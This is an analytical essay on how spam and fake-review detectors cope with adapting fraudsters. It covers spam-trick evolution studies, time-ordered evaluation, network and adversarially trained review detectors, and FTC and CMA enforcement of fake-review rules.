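Some tricks are harder to give up than others, which may explain much of the difference. A spammer can easily stop using capitals. The last trick in the table is harder to drop because it involves the greeting that one mail computer sends to another, and a greeting made of numbers often comes from an infected home computer. Five of the ten tricks that Calais Guerra and colleagues list as surviving involve this greeting. Spammers relied on infected computers because they were so cheap. *Spam and the Ongoing Battle for the Inbox* (Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman, 2007) reports that one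 supplier rented them out for $3 a month each. A message that matches one rule can also still get through, because the filter acts on the total score. A spammer could therefore keep a trick that was hard to give up and avoid matching other rules.

In *Spam Construction Trends*, Irwin and Friedman repeated Pu and Webb's study using 169,274 spam messages that arrived in South Africa between 2003 and 2007. They classed 51% of the tricks as extinct and 31% as co-existing, compared with 48% and 13% in the original. The rest fluctuated too much to fit either pattern. Irwin and Friedman used a different release of SpamAssassin and had to devise their own method of sorting the tricks, because Pu and Webb hadn't published theirs.

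Both studies found that about half of the tricks went extinct, but this probably overstates how many tricks spammers abandoned. Irwin and Friedman's formula also counts a trick as extinct if it was almost entirely absent throughout the study period, and most of their extinct tricks never appeared in 10% or more of any month's spam.

### How quickly did spam change?

In 2004 Terry Sullivan argued that the volatility of spam was a myth. According to Calais Guerra and colleagues, Sullivan applied SpamAssassin's rules to 2,500 messages and then used principal component analysis, which combines many overlapping measurements into a few while keeping as much of the variation as possible. Two combined measurements kept 86% of the information, with 70% in one that didn't change over time and 16% in one that did.

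The spam came from Thomas Juntunen, who had kept every spam message he received since late 2000. Juntunen (2004) described the result on the SpamBayes developers' mailing list, after one of the developers warned that even week-old test messages might be out of date. He said he had about 12,000 messages, so Sullivan may have analysed only some of them.

Spam can change slowly overall and still get past a filter. If a message scores 5.5 against a threshold of 5 and the spammer removes one trick worth a point, the message now scores 4.5 and reaches the inbox, even though the rest of it is unchanged. Sullivan's method also made spam look steadier than it was, because it measured only the tricks that SpamAssassin already had rules for and would have missed completely new ones.

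Goodman and colleagues reported evidence for both views. Cormack ran the spam section of TREC, a US government-supported programme for testing search and filtering software. Tests there showed that new and old filters performed about as well on new email as on old, with no material difference related to the email's age. But filters trained on recent spam did much better than filters trained on spam only a few weeks older. Both results make sense if spammers kept changing their methods without making spam harder to catch overall. Goodman and colleagues raised this possibility, which resembles the repeated game where Dalvi's simulated spammer kept returning to words it had dropped.

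The longest study covers 1998 to 2013. In *A Study on Evolution of Email Spam Over Fifteen Years* (2013), Wang, Irani and Pu analysed 5.1 million messages from the archive that Calais Guerra's team had used. They found large changes:

- **Topics.** "Business news" was the most common topic for most of the time before 2004. The lead then changed hands often, and by 2013 it had passed to "account information", which included fake notices from social networks.
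- **Links.** The share of spam containing web links rose and fell repeatedly, with peaks in 2004, 2008 and 2012.
- **Copied recipients.** Spammers often listed many people in the "CC" and "BCC" fields between 1999 and 2004, but seldom did so from 2011 to 2013.
- **Routes.** The average message passed through two computers on its way in 1998 and nearly eight in 2013.

Wang and colleagues concluded that the spam business was becoming more sophisticated and "capricious". They suggest that spammers stopped copying in long lists of people partly because filters had started counting them, and that longer routes made senders harder to trace. Both explanations are plausible, but the archive holds no genuine mail, so it can't show whether ordinary messages were also taking longer routes by 2013. Spammers also had a good reason to imitate social networks regardless of filters, because many people used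 them by then.

### Did the filters cause the changes?

A filter based on last year's spam would fit this year's spam less well even if no spammer had reacted to it. Developers write rules for tricks that are common at the time, and some will be at their peak and about to become less common.

Suppose spammers have 100 tricks. Each year, a random 20 of them each appear in 5% of spam, and the other 80 each appear in 1%. Developers write rules against this year's 20 popular tricks. Next year, on average, only 4 of those 20 will be popular again, so the average share of the 20 will drop from 5% to 1.8%. The rules would seem to have worked, even though the tricks rose and fell purely by chance. Real tricks stay popular for longer, so the effect would be smaller but still present.

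The same problem affects the finding that filter releases did best on spam from the year before they came out. Developers can write rules only for spam they have already seen, so we would expect this pattern even if spammers had not reacted to each release. It is therefore not the clear sign of a reaction that Calais Guerra and colleagues take it to be.

A better test would compare tricks that filters had begun to detect with equally common tricks that they hadn't. The SpamAssassin data could supply some of the undetected tricks, since a trick that was first given a rule in 2007 had none in 2005. Even that comparison would be biased, because a trick that was given a rule in 2007 had probably been spreading until then.

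Goodman and colleagues come closest to such a test, with data on two HTML tricks that spammers used to hide words in messages sent to Hotmail, Microsoft's email service. One replaced letters with numerical codes, which was easy to detect because genuine messages rarely do this. The other split words with invisible comments or tags, which spammers could do in many ways, some of them difficult to detect. Spammers stopped using the letter codes soon after Hotmail and others began to detect them. The share of spam sent to Hotmail that contained the codes fell from 5% in 2003 to 0% in 2004, while the share that contained split words rose from 7% to 15%.

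The HTML trick that filters could easily catch vanished, while use of its close substitute doubled. If spammers had lost interest in HTML, both tricks should have declined. This is better evidence of cause than anything in the SpamAssassin study, but it covers only two tricks, which Goodman and colleagues chose to illustrate their point.

They also describe how spammers sent text as images and how email providers responded. Spammers first put their text in an image stored on a website, and providers blocked images from the web. Spammers then attached the images to the messages, and providers began searching for copies of the same image. Spammers responded by altering each copy at random, and some cut the image into pieces that joined up only on the reader's screen. The order of these changes is hard to explain unless spammers were watching what the providers did.

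Spammers could easily see what Hotmail's filter blocked, because anyone could open an account, send test messages to it until one got through, and then start the real mailing. Some spammers kept checking their test accounts during the mailing and changed the messages if they stopped arriving. Goodman and colleagues report that some of Hotmail's techniques worked well on a broad range of historical data, but that spammers adapted within a week of deployment.

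Not all spammers faced the same filters, though. Goodman and colleagues note that tactics differed between recipients and that large services attracted targeted attacks. In the archive that Wang and colleagues studied, fewer than 5% of messages ever had an image attached. The archive's trap addresses may have received little of the spam designed to beat Hotmail, in which case studies of the archive would understate how much spammers adapted.

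### Testing a detector in time order

Hotmail's experience raises the question of how to test a detector before using it. Splitting the data randomly into training and test sets would leak information from the future into training. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) calls this "temporal bias" and describes it as one of two faults that invalidate a large fraction of published detection results. The other is "spatial bias", where the test set has a mix of malicious and harmless examples that wouldn't occur in any realistic deployment. The same source also points out that a dataset collected at a single moment can't reveal drift, however researchers divide it.

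The remedy is to test in time order. The researcher sorts the reviews by date and has the detector judge the first batch, then reveals that batch's labels so the detector can learn from them before judging the next. This continues to the end of the data, and the score covers all the predictions. This method is called prequential evaluation, and the batches can be as small as a single review.

Testing in time order usually assumes that the right labels arrive as soon as the detector makes its predictions. This assumption matters when fraudsters change tricks. Suppose they adopt a new one every three months, and the detector catches 30% of fakes before it has trained on labelled examples of the current trick and 90% afterwards.

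| When the labels arrive | Average recall |
|---|---|
| After one month | 70% |
| After two months | 50% |
| After three months | 30% |

A random split of the same reviews would give about 90%, because the training data would contain examples of every trick. An ordinary time-ordered test with monthly batches would give 70%. But the reviews Amazon deleted in He's study had been up for more than 100 days on average. If Amazon's labels came only from such deletions, the last row of the table would be the most realistic.

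Old data also can't contain spammers' reactions to a new detector, which is probably why Hotmail's techniques did well on historical mail. Testing in time order shows how well a detector handles the changes in the data, including spammers' adaptations to other detectors, but not how well it would handle their adaptations to the new detector itself.

### Do fake reviews drift too?

In 2021 Mohawesh and colleagues tested detectors on four sets of Yelp reviews and measured how much the reviews changed over time. The detectors tended to do worse when the reviews had changed more, and the correlation was strong.

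The correlation doesn't show who or what caused the drift. Ordinary reviews also change over time. *Drift Happens* (2026), a study of how different models cope with such change, uses Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023 to predict star ratings from the text. It reports strong drift, which it attributes to changes in language, consumer behaviour and how people use the platform. Nobody wrote those reviews to mislead a model that predicts stars. The drift in Yelp data could also come from the labels. If Yelp's filter supplied them, as it usually does in research on Yelp, a change to the filter would look like a change in the fakes.

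de Arriba-Pérez, García-Méndez and colleagues (2024), in *Online detection and infographic explanation of spam reviews with data drift adaptation*, tested a detector in time order on Yelp reviews from 2004 to 2015. Their best model was a set of decision trees that learned from each review after judging it. On its own, this model was 66.0% accurate. They then added software that compared recent reviews with older ones and that retuned and retrained the model when both the words and the model's accuracy had changed enough. This happened 14 times, and accuracy rose to 78.8%.

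A better way of responding to drift therefore helped, but some ways lowered accuracy. The model reached 66.0% with no drift-detecting software. When de Arriba-Pérez and colleagues replaced their own detector with two standard alternatives, accuracy was 60.6% with ADWIN and 54.6% with EDDM. EDDM flagged drift 793 times, and the team thinks that so much retraining did harm. They also compare their result with the 62.35% accuracy that Mohawesh and colleagues had reported on Yelp reviews from New York.

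The 78.8% still overstates how well the detector would do on a live site. About 10% of the original reviews were labelled spam, but half of those in the test sample were. The published scores imply that the detector caught about 91% of the spam and wrongly flagged about 33% of the other reviews. If 10% of reviews were spam, as in the original data, only about 24% of the reviews it flagged would be spam.

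The detector also received each review's label right after classifying it, and one of its inputs was the account's record of known spamming. Yelp's filter tends to label all of a person's reviews the same way, so an account's earlier labels can be a strong hint about the next one. A platform testing its own detector wouldn't have correct labels supplied like this.

### A comparison with unreliable news

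Research on news allows a cleaner comparison between a detector trained once and one that keeps learning. For *Robust Fake News Detection Over Time and Attack* (2019), Horne, Nørregaard and Adali collected more than 158,000 articles from 48 news sources over 40 weeks in 2018. They labelled each article by its source, so every article from an outlet that repeatedly published false stories counted as unreliable. They trained a model on two weeks of articles, using features such as punctuation, reading difficulty and emotional language, and tested it on each later week.

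The model's AUC for telling unreliable sources from mainstream ones fell slowly, from 0.94 at the start to 0.87 after 38 weeks. By then, the AUC of models retrained every week was up to 0.08 higher. Relying on one kind of evidence was riskier, since the AUC of a model that used only the style of the articles fell from 0.94 to 0.74.

Some of the model's initial AUC of 0.94 came from testing it on sources that were also in its training data. When Horne and colleagues tested it on new sources, its AUC started at 0.86. Switching to new sources therefore lowered the AUC by about as much as 38 weeks of change did.

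They also simulated sources that tried to evade the model by adding sentences from mainstream articles to their own. The fixed model got worse as more sources took part and as they copied more. The model retrained every week on the last eight weeks of articles also got worse at first but recovered within weeks, even when the copied text was longer than the original article.

This is encouraging, but the simulated sources made only one change and kept it. Real spammers would have tested the retrained model and tried something else. The weekly retraining also depended on getting labels without manual labelling, by giving each new article the label of its source.

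In another simulation, they removed one unreliable source's articles from the training data but kept them in the test data. The model did as well as before for eight weeks, then its performance fell sharply once the old examples no longer influenced it. The source was the most prolific of the unreliable ones, which may explain why the drop was so large. A review platform could similarly run out of labelled examples if nobody reports or investigates a common kind of fake.

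### What email has that reviews lack

Spam filters eventually worked fairly well for email users. In 2007 Goodman and colleagues estimated that spam made up as much as 80% of all mail but that only a small fraction of it reached anyone. They described spam as roughly under control from the user's point of view, though only because researchers kept updating the filters. Their account and the 15-year study both predate software that can write a fluent new message for every recipient, so neither shows how well filters cope with such messages. Even the earlier success depended on several conditions that differ for reviews.

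| | Email spam | Fake reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Who can recognise it | Usually the recipient | Often only the people who arranged it |
| What it has to contain | Usually a link, an address or an offer | A rating |
| What an identity check proves | Which domain sent the message | Which account posted, and perhaps that it bought the product |
| How many it takes | Often millions | Sometimes fewer than 20 |

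Spam filters benefited most from the help of email recipients. Microsoft's first filter learned from mail that 20 people had sorted by hand, and it then went many months without an update. By 2007 Hotmail was asking more than 100,000 volunteers a day to label a message sent to them as spam or good. Their labels let Hotmail learn about new tricks quickly, and the volunteers could usually give the right answer. If Amazon asked 100,000 shoppers a day to label reviews, many of the labels would be guesses, because shoppers can't see who paid for a review.

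Spam that sells something, such as pills, must also tell the reader how to buy it, so a filter can look for that link or address whatever the rest of the message contains. Spammers try to hide it. In *Is Email Business Dying?*, Wang, Irani and Pu (2014) describe messages that included many links to legitimate sites such as Facebook and Google, which forced filters to check them all. But those messages still had to include the real link, whereas a fake five-star review doesn't need one.

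The volume of spam also helps email filters. Spammers sent the same advertisement to huge numbers of people, so providers could collect copies at trap addresses and search for similar messages elsewhere. To evade this, a spammer had to find wording that the main filter would pass and then vary it for each recipient. A seller who needs only 19 reviews, as the invented company in the Which? investigation did, can avoid repeated wording by asking 19 people to write their own.

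Sender authentication is closer to what review sites have. It lets a receiving computer check that a message came from the domain it names. One such system, SenderID, came out in 2004, and within about three years nearly 40% of non-spam email complied with it. At first spammers used it more than legitimate senders did, because anyone could register a new domain and prove that a message came from it. Goodman and colleagues explain that authentication stops spammers from posing as trusted senders and lets filters build up a good reputation for honest ones, but was never meant to stop spam directly.

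Amazon's "Verified Purchase" label has the same limitation, since refunded customers get it too. A good reputation is also less useful on a review site than in email. A spammer would have to break into a bank's systems to use the bank's reputation, but a broker can recruit ordinary shoppers whose accounts already have a good reputation by offering them a free product, such as a vacuum cleaner.

Review platforms have some advantages over email providers. Email is an open system, so a provider has to handle messages from computers it doesn't control. A review site can require an account, limit how often each account posts, and compare each review with its own records of purchases and deliveries. It can also hold a review for a week before publishing it, or remove it months later, after investigators have exposed the broker who arranged it.

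## Which defences hold up when fraudsters adapt?

A review site's control over accounts and purchase records is useful only if fraudsters can't get round it cheaply. To judge whether a defence will last, we need to know what it costs to evade, what assumptions it relies on, and whether anyone has tested it against an opponent who adapts. The cost probably matters most, but researchers have measured it least. Several teams have tested detectors against simulated fraudsters, but tests with real ones are rare.

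### Can sellers hide their shared reviewers?

Software can reword a review for almost nothing, but a seller still needs people to post it. He's team had a list of about 1,500 Amazon products whose sellers were recruiting reviewers on Facebook. *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure*, which they wrote with two colleagues, tests whether shared reviewers can identify such products. It compares them with 2,714 competitors from the same search results, using a network that links two products if anyone reviewed both.

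The most useful measure was the clustering coefficient. Suppose a humidifier shares reviewers with four other products. Those four products form six pairs. If the products in five of those pairs also share reviewers with each other, the humidifier's coefficient is 5 ÷ 6, or 0.83. The next most useful measure was eigenvector centrality, which is high for a product that shares many reviewers with products that are themselves well connected.

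The team trained classifiers on a random 80% of the products and tested them on the rest.

| Evidence | Review buyers caught | Competitors wrongly flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 80% | 16% | 82% |
| Metadata (ratings, timing, photos and so on) | 75% | 14% | 81% |
| Text | 56% | 7% | 77% |
| Images | 34% | 21% | 60% |
| Everything | 83% | 12% | 86% |

UCLA Anderson Review's *To Spot Fake Online Reviews, Target the Reviewers* gives the accuracy as 93%, but that figure matches the combined model's AUC.

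The network model was the most accurate of those using a single kind of evidence, but it beat the metadata model by only one percentage point and wrongly flagged more than twice as many competitors as the text model. If 50 of every 1,000 products on a site had bought reviews, the network model would catch about 40 of them and wrongly flag 153 others, a precision of 21%. The text model would catch 28 and wrongly flag 67, a precision of 29%. A stricter threshold might bring the network model's precision up to the text model's, since the network model had the higher AUC.

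The better argument for using the network is that it should be harder to disguise, because sellers who buy fake reviews draw on the same small pool of people, and this creates the clusters. The share of reviews with photos, the third most useful measure in the combined model, is easier to change, because a broker can give buyers different instructions.

#### Brokers who spread their reviewers

How much harder is it to disguise the network? If two products each buy *k* reviews from people picked at random from a pool of *N*, the expected number of reviewers they share is

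shared reviewers = *k*² ÷ *N*

If each product has 20 reviews from people picked at random from a pool of 1,000, two products share 0.4 reviewers on average, and about a third of all pairs of products share at least one. With a pool of 10,000 people, only 4% of pairs would.

For comparison, the team also studied Amazon's entire Home & Kitchen category, with about 65,000 products, 11 million reviews and 6.1 million reviewers. The average product had about 169 reviews. If those customers had chosen products at random, any two products would have shared an average of 0.0047 reviewers. A broker selling 20 reviews per product would need a pool of about 85,000 reviewers to keep the overlap that low. Real customers don't choose at random, since someone who buys a kettle may also buy a toaster, so a smaller pool would probably be enough.

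The Facebook groups had roughly 368,000 memberships in total, so even if many people joined more than one group, there may have been enough recruits to hide the clusters. The clusters probably appeared because a minority of members did much of the reviewing. Brokers could limit how often they used each person, but they would have to keep finding new recruits and give up reviewers whose earlier reviews had escaped removal. Nobody has measured how difficult that would be. Organisers on app stores already claim to have thousands of people posting from their own phones, so it must be feasible in some places.

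Recruits would gain little by reviewing their ordinary purchases as cover. Those reviews would add links to honest sellers' products but wouldn't remove the links between products with paid reviews.

#### New products

A new product with five reviews has only a small network, but a platform can look at what else the five reviewers have reviewed. If each has posted 30 paid reviews, they could link the new product to as many as 150 others, whereas five first-time recruits would link it to none. The platform also has to allow for honest enthusiasts and members of free-sample schemes, who may review many of the same new products.

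Few of the products in the study were new, so the accuracy figures are mostly for older products. The study also split the data randomly, which makes the test easier than judging a new broker's customers.

The team also tried to find review buyers without labels, by using software to sort the Home & Kitchen products into 20 groups. Two of the groups contained only 3.4% of the products but about 70% of those the trained classifier flagged as likely buyers. This check is partly circular, because the grouping and the classifier both used network measures. Still, the grouping would give a platform with no labelled examples about 2,200 products to investigate first.

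None of this tested how sellers would respond. The team acknowledged that Amazon might already have been using a similar method. If so, the clusters persisted anyway, perhaps because spreading reviewers out was too expensive or the penalties for getting caught were too small.

### Training on simulated disguises

Another approach is to train a detector on some of the ways fraudsters might disguise fake reviews before they use them. *Securing Behavior-based Opinion Spam Detection* (Ge, Ma and colleagues, 2018) describes a program called EMERAL that plans fake-review campaigns, and a detector called DETER that was trained on the results.

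DETER checks each product's reviews, a week at a time on Amazon or a month at a time on Yelp, for warning signs such as a surge in reviews, a jump in the average rating or an unusual mix of star ratings. EMERAL simulates a fraudster who wants to raise the average rating without triggering these warnings, and so tries to keep each sign below the level that the product had exceeded in only a fifth of earlier periods.

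To hide an odd mix of stars, EMERAL looks for the mix *p* that gives the desired average while staying as close as possible to the normal mix *n*. It measures the distance between them as

KL = Σ *p*(*r*) × ln(*p*(*r*) ÷ *n*(*r*))

where *p*(*r*) and *n*(*r*) are the shares of ratings with *r* stars. The distance is 0 if the two mixes are the same.

Suppose a restaurant normally averages 3.7 stars and a fraudster wants 4.0 this month. In this invented case, the least conspicuous mix is:

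| | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal mix | 10% | 10% | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Disguised mix | 6% | 7% | 17% | 21% | 49% |

If the restaurant has 100 genuine reviews that month, 30 five-star fakes would raise the average to 4.0. With the disguised mix, the fraudster needs about 68 fakes, 43 of them five-star, to reach the same average. That is more than twice as many reviews to buy, and the extra ones may themselves look like a surge.

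Ge and colleagues found the same conflict in data on 383 Amazon products and 327 Yelp restaurants. They identified nine combinations of signs that a fraudster might want to hide. Five included the mix of star ratings, and EMERAL could hide these only by posting some negative reviews, which left little benefit for the product. It could hide the other four with only positive reviews, which worked in more than 70% of the periods and raised ratings much more effectively. They thought a rational fraudster would choose to hide the number of reviews and any sudden or unexpected change in the average rating.

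For DETER, they pooled examples of all nine disguises and trained one simple classifier on them.

| Simulated disguise | AUC on Amazon | AUC on Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| All nine, equally often | 93% | 80% |
| The five that hid the mix of stars | 96–98% | 95–98% |
| The one a rational fraudster would choose | 74% | 71% |

DETER was therefore best at catching the disguises that fraudsters had least reason to use. On Yelp, a simpler method trained a separate classifier for each disguise and used whichever gave the highest score. It did better than DETER on all four profitable disguises but much worse on the five unprofitable ones. Its AUC was 78% against the disguise a rational fraudster would choose.

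The labels may also have made the test easier. Ge and colleagues labelled a period "spammed" if EMERAL found a way to attack it and "not spammed" if it failed. Periods that are easy to attack may have differed from the others beforehand, for instance by having fewer reviews. A classifier could then score well partly by recognising which periods were easy to attack. The scores for the five disguises that often failed seem most likely to be inflated in this way.

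EMERAL also generated attacks on new products, using the early reviews of other products to estimate what was normal. One strategy was to post as many five-star reviews as possible without causing an unusual surge. Detectors trained on such attacks caught them far better than the best detector built around a single set of signs. Unlike methods that compare a product with its own past, this method could be used before a new product has any history.

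### Which missed fakes do the most damage?

DETER treats every attacked period as equally important. Dou, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Spammer Detection by Nash Reinforcement Learning*, instead tried to limit how much money fake reviews could make. Their detector, Nash-Detect, uses estimates from earlier research on Yelp of how ratings affect a business's revenue:

revenue = 0.035 × (business's average rating − average of all reviews on the site) + 0.036 × (average rating from elite reviewers) + 1

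Elite reviewers are people whose contributions Yelp has recognised, and a baseline business has a revenue of 1. Dou and colleagues define the "practical effect" of a campaign as the change in revenue from the fakes that the detector misses:

practical effect = 0.035 × change in average rating + 0.036 × change in elite average

An elite five-star review counts in both averages. Elite reviewers are scarce, so a single review from one can change the second average a lot.

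A hypothetical restaurant has 100 genuine reviews that average 3.5 stars, including 5 elite reviews that average 3. A fraudster submits 100 five-star fakes, 95 from new accounts and 5 from elite ones. The detector catches 95 fakes and misses 5.

| The 5 missed fakes came from | Recall | Change in average | Change in elite average | Gain in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New accounts | 95% | +0.07 | 0 | 0.25% |
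| Elite accounts | 95% | +0.07 | +1 | 3.85% |

Recall is the same in both rows, but the gain is 15 times as large in the second. A fraudster could even post the 95 obvious fakes as decoys to occupy the platform's investigators. In simulated attacks on Yelp data, Dou and colleagues found that the attacks' practical effect barely fell as most detectors' recall rose from zero to 80%.

#### A game between five attacks and five detectors

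Nash-Detect combines five existing detectors and chooses how much weight to give each. An imaginary fraudster chooses how often to use each of five attacks. Four of the attacks post from elite accounts, either at random or by picking the account that currently looks least suspicious to a particular kind of detector. The fifth uses each new account once. With *q* for the detector weights and *p* for the attack frequencies, the game is

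min over *q*, max over *p*, of Σ max(0, practical effect)

where the sum covers all the businesses that the fraudster promotes. The platform wants the weights that leave the fraudster with the smallest gain, even if the fraudster responds with the most damaging mix of attacks.

A single detector does badly in this game. Fraudar, which looks for unusually dense groups of accounts and products, cut the practical effect of one attack using elite accounts to 1.42 on Chicago data, while the other four detectors left it at about 4.9. But a fraudster who knew that the platform used Fraudar could raise the effect back to 4.9 by picking elite accounts at random. Attacks using new accounts had an effect of only 0.5 to 0.6 against any of the detectors.

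Dou and colleagues trained Nash-Detect over 50 rounds. In each round, a simulated fraudster attacked and the platform removed the 1% of reviews that looked most suspicious. The fraudster then used the more profitable attacks more often, and the platform gave more weight to detectors that were better at spotting the most damaging reviews it had missed. After training, they tested the weights on new sets of fraudulent accounts. On two of three Yelp datasets, attacks had a smaller average effect against Nash-Detect than against any single detector or all five weighted equally. Fraudar, one of the five detectors, did better on the third dataset, where more of the test accounts had posted over 100 reviews and formed large, dense groups.

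The fraudster adapted during training but not in this test, which used the five attacks equally often. More importantly, as Dou and colleagues acknowledge, the training protects only against mixtures of those five attacks. It doesn't cover a broker who recruits thousands of established reviewers and uses each one once. Nor does it cover one who times reviews carefully, because Nash-Detect's fraudster doesn't control timing or wording. Adding these attacks to the training would help, but developers can't add an attack until someone has thought of it.

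Nash-Detect also doesn't penalise false positives, on the assumption that human inspectors will restore any genuine review it flags. People are poor at recognising fakes, so a real platform would lose some of those reviews. The revenue estimates come from Yelp, and another site would need its own. Even without exact figures, a platform could record how much each missed fake changed a rating, which recall doesn't measure.

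### Amazon's version uses a language model

In the workshop paper *ProFraudGuard*, Amazon researchers Singh, Kumar and Nagarajan (2026) trained a detector against a language model that kept generating new frauds. They tested it on fraudulent business registrations, not reviews. The detector has less than a second to assess each registration, using little more than a business name and an email address.

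The language model earns a reward when its invented registrations get low risk scores. The reward is larger if they differ from known frauds and smaller if they just copy honest registrations. The detector then trains on these invented registrations along with real data, and training alternates between the two for six rounds. This happens offline, so only the small, fast detector has to run on real applicants.

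Singh and colleagues tested three detectors on about 18,000 registrations from a later month, which investigators had labelled.

| Training | Precision among the riskiest 10% | Area under precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|
| Two years of past registrations | 86% | 47% |
| The same, plus recent data and frauds from a fixed language model | 83% | 38% |
| The same, plus recent data and frauds from a language model that adapts | 91% | 59% |

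(The last column summarises precision across all levels of recall.)

Training on frauds from the fixed model made the detector worse, partly because many were badly formatted or repetitive, so a platform can't assume that all synthetic fakes will help. Training on the adaptive model's frauds did help, but the comparison with the first row may overstate the improvement because the third detector had also trained on more recent registrations.

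Singh and colleagues' system found 21.51% more fraud than earlier defences had. Most of that gain, 18.46 percentage points, came from the detector trained only on past registrations, and adversarial training added the other 3.05. They also estimated offline that the adversarial training could increase annual savings by 17.6%, but they did not report how real fraudsters responded to it.

Even a similar system for reviews would have trouble with refunded customers, because practice on invented wording wouldn't reveal their refunds.

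### Raising the cost outside the detector

Stopping fraudulent registrations could still reduce fake reviews indirectly, because a ban has little effect on a seller who can register again under a new name. A platform can also make fraud harder or riskier by checking purchases, penalising sellers or pursuing brokers.

#### Purchase checks

Requiring a purchase stops people from reviewing things they never bought, which matters most on sites where anyone can post. It doesn't stop reviewers whose purchases are refunded, but it probably deters attacks on rivals. For the $25 product in the earlier example, a fake positive review costs the seller $19.40, because Amazon returns most of the price to the seller. A rival who pays for a negative review gets nothing back, so at the same tax and PayPal rates the attack costs $27.37, and the victim makes an $8 profit on the extra sale.

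*Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* gives this cost as a likely reason the Facebook groups traded only in positive reviews. It adds that any customers the victim loses may go to many competitors, so the attacker gains only some of them.

There is little direct evidence of how much a purchase requirement reduces fraud. Ott and colleagues estimated that fake reviews were less common on Hotels.com, which required a booking, than on TripAdvisor, which did not. That is consistent with the requirement reducing fraud, but the two sites also differed in other ways.

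#### Penalties for sellers

The network study reported that Amazon mostly targeted the people who wrote fake reviews, and recommended targeting sellers instead. Banning sellers would be harsh on those flagged by mistake, and could encourage people to buy fake praise for a rival to get the rival banned. The study therefore recommended pushing suspected products far enough down the search results to cancel the profit from buying reviews.

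Demotion would still hurt many honest sellers. Suppose a review campaign earns $500, and the platform uses the combined model, which caught 83% of the sellers who bought reviews. Demotion would have to cost each seller about $600 for the average campaign to lose money. If 50 of 1,000 products had bought reviews, the model would flag about 42 of them and 113 honest ones. Honest sellers would lose roughly $68,000 in total, and those who bought reviews $25,000. A platform would need much better precision, or a human investigation, before using even this milder penalty.

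An attacker could also still frame a rival by buying fake reviews of its product. Twenty paid reviews of the $25 product would cost about $547. If the demotion cost the rival $600, this would be a poor investment, because the attacker would gain only part of the lost business. If the demotion cost the rival $10,000, the attacker could make a large profit. Larger penalties deter more fraud but also make framing more attractive.

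#### Action against brokers

UCLA Anderson Review reports that Amazon sued the administrators of more than 10,000 Facebook groups in July 2022, and that Facebook had removed a group with more than 43,000 members earlier that year. Having fewer groups should make reviewers harder to recruit. It should also make the remaining fake reviews easier to detect, because if brokers have half as many people to choose from, any two of their products will share twice as many reviewers on average.

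Brokers can move elsewhere, though, and Osborne found them still operating openly on Facebook in October 2026. The trade might have grown without the lawsuits, so this doesn't prove the lawsuits failed. But if brokers move to places that outsiders can't watch, researchers will also lose their best source of labelled products.

The best measured effect of any enforcement comes from 2020, when Amazon briefly deleted reviews en masse and sellers who had just bought reviews didn't get the usual rise in sales. This suggests that quick, widespread removal can make fraud unprofitable, at least for a short time. Because the deletions ended, it's unclear whether sellers would have found a way round them.

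### Have laws made a difference yet?

The US rule on fake reviews took effect on 21 October 2024. It covers people who write, sell or buy fake reviews, including AI-generated ones, and counts a star rating without text as a review (Everything-PR, *FTC Fake Review Rule*, 2026). The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation. The rule lets the FTC go straight to federal court to seek such penalties (National Law Review, *Seeing Stars*, 2026).

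How well the penalty deters fraudsters depends on how likely they are to pay it. If each fake review carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of the maximum penalty, the expected cost would be $5.31. For the $25 product, that would raise the break-even point from 2.4 to about 3.1 extra sales. The real chance is probably far lower, given how many fakes platforms block each year. Brokers abroad, like those Oak and Shafiq surveyed, may have even less to fear from a US court.

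Enforcement started slowly. By late December 2025, the FTC had sent ten warning letters and alleged a violation of the rule in one case (DLA Piper, 2025). That case, against Growth Cave, was mainly about false claims of what customers could earn, but the FTC also alleged that the company had used testimonials from people who didn't disclose that they worked for it. Crowell & Moring reports that the FTC chose whom to warn using consumer complaints and information from companies. Regulators who rely on complaints will tend to miss paid praise, just as platforms do.

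The FTC has since brought a larger case, with the US Justice Department and the state of Illinois, against Premium Home Service. The complaint seeks penalties partly for alleged violations of the rule, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule*. Minnesota's attorney general filed a separate lawsuit with similar claims. In November 2026 the fashion retailer SHEIN agreed to pay customers $100 million to settle FTC claims, Newsroom America reports. The FTC claimed that SHEIN had suppressed negative reviews, but the settlement also covered broken shipping promises and other complaints, so the sum doesn't show how much review fraud alone costs a company.

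The FTC has also withdrawn its 2024 order against Rytr, which banned the company from offering any AI service that wrote customer reviews. Mondaq reports that the FTC reconsidered the case after an executive order from President Trump. It concluded that its complaint had not met the legal requirements and that the Rytr order placed an undue burden on AI innovation. People who post fake reviews written with such a tool can still break the review rule.

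In the UK, the CMA can fine companies without going to court first. Cochrane (2026) reports in *Direct consumer enforcement* that the CMA had imposed more than £11.8 million in fines since April. The settlements Cochrane describes were about pricing. Five investigations into reviews, involving Autotrader, Feefo, Dignity, Just Eat and Pasta Evangelists, were still open in October 2026.

Cochrane, who runs the CMA's consumer protection work, says that businesses hosting reviews should have effective systems to prevent misleading content and should act promptly on problems. This puts pressure on platforms, which are easier to find than brokers. But regulators can't easily enforce that standard without knowing a system's error rate, which removal figures don't provide. Neither regulator has published an estimate of how much its rules have reduced fake reviews.

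### Secrecy and the reviewer's right to an explanation

A platform that removes a genuine review owes its author some explanation, but a fraudster can learn from the same explanation. Dou and colleagues list three sources that professional fraudsters could study: published research, reviews that platforms have labelled as fake, and websites that explain their verdicts on suspicious products.

Secrecy may protect platforms less than they hope, since so much is already public. Ge and colleagues tested a simulated fraudster that knew which signs the detector looked for but guessed two of the detector's settings wrongly. It still raised products' rankings by nearly as much per fake review as it did with the correct settings.

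They also argued that a platform could safely publish DETER, because a fraudster who hid all the signs it used would gain little. Their results support this for the disguises that require negative reviews, but the argument is less convincing for the profitable disguise, against which DETER's AUC was only 74% or 71%. They also inferred that publishing was safe from the weight DETER gave each sign, without letting the simulated fraudster study the finished detector and try again.

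How much secrecy helps depends on what the platform is hiding. Fraudsters will soon stop using a phrase if they learn that the platform removes reviews containing it, but knowing that it checks purchases doesn't spare them from having to make one. Platforms therefore have good reason to rely on evidence that is expensive to fake, and they can be more open about using it.

An explanation also needn't describe the detector. Suppose a platform removes someone's review of a kettle. It could tell the reviewer:

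- **That the review is gone.** Fraudsters can already find this out by looking at the page, while honest reviewers may never check.
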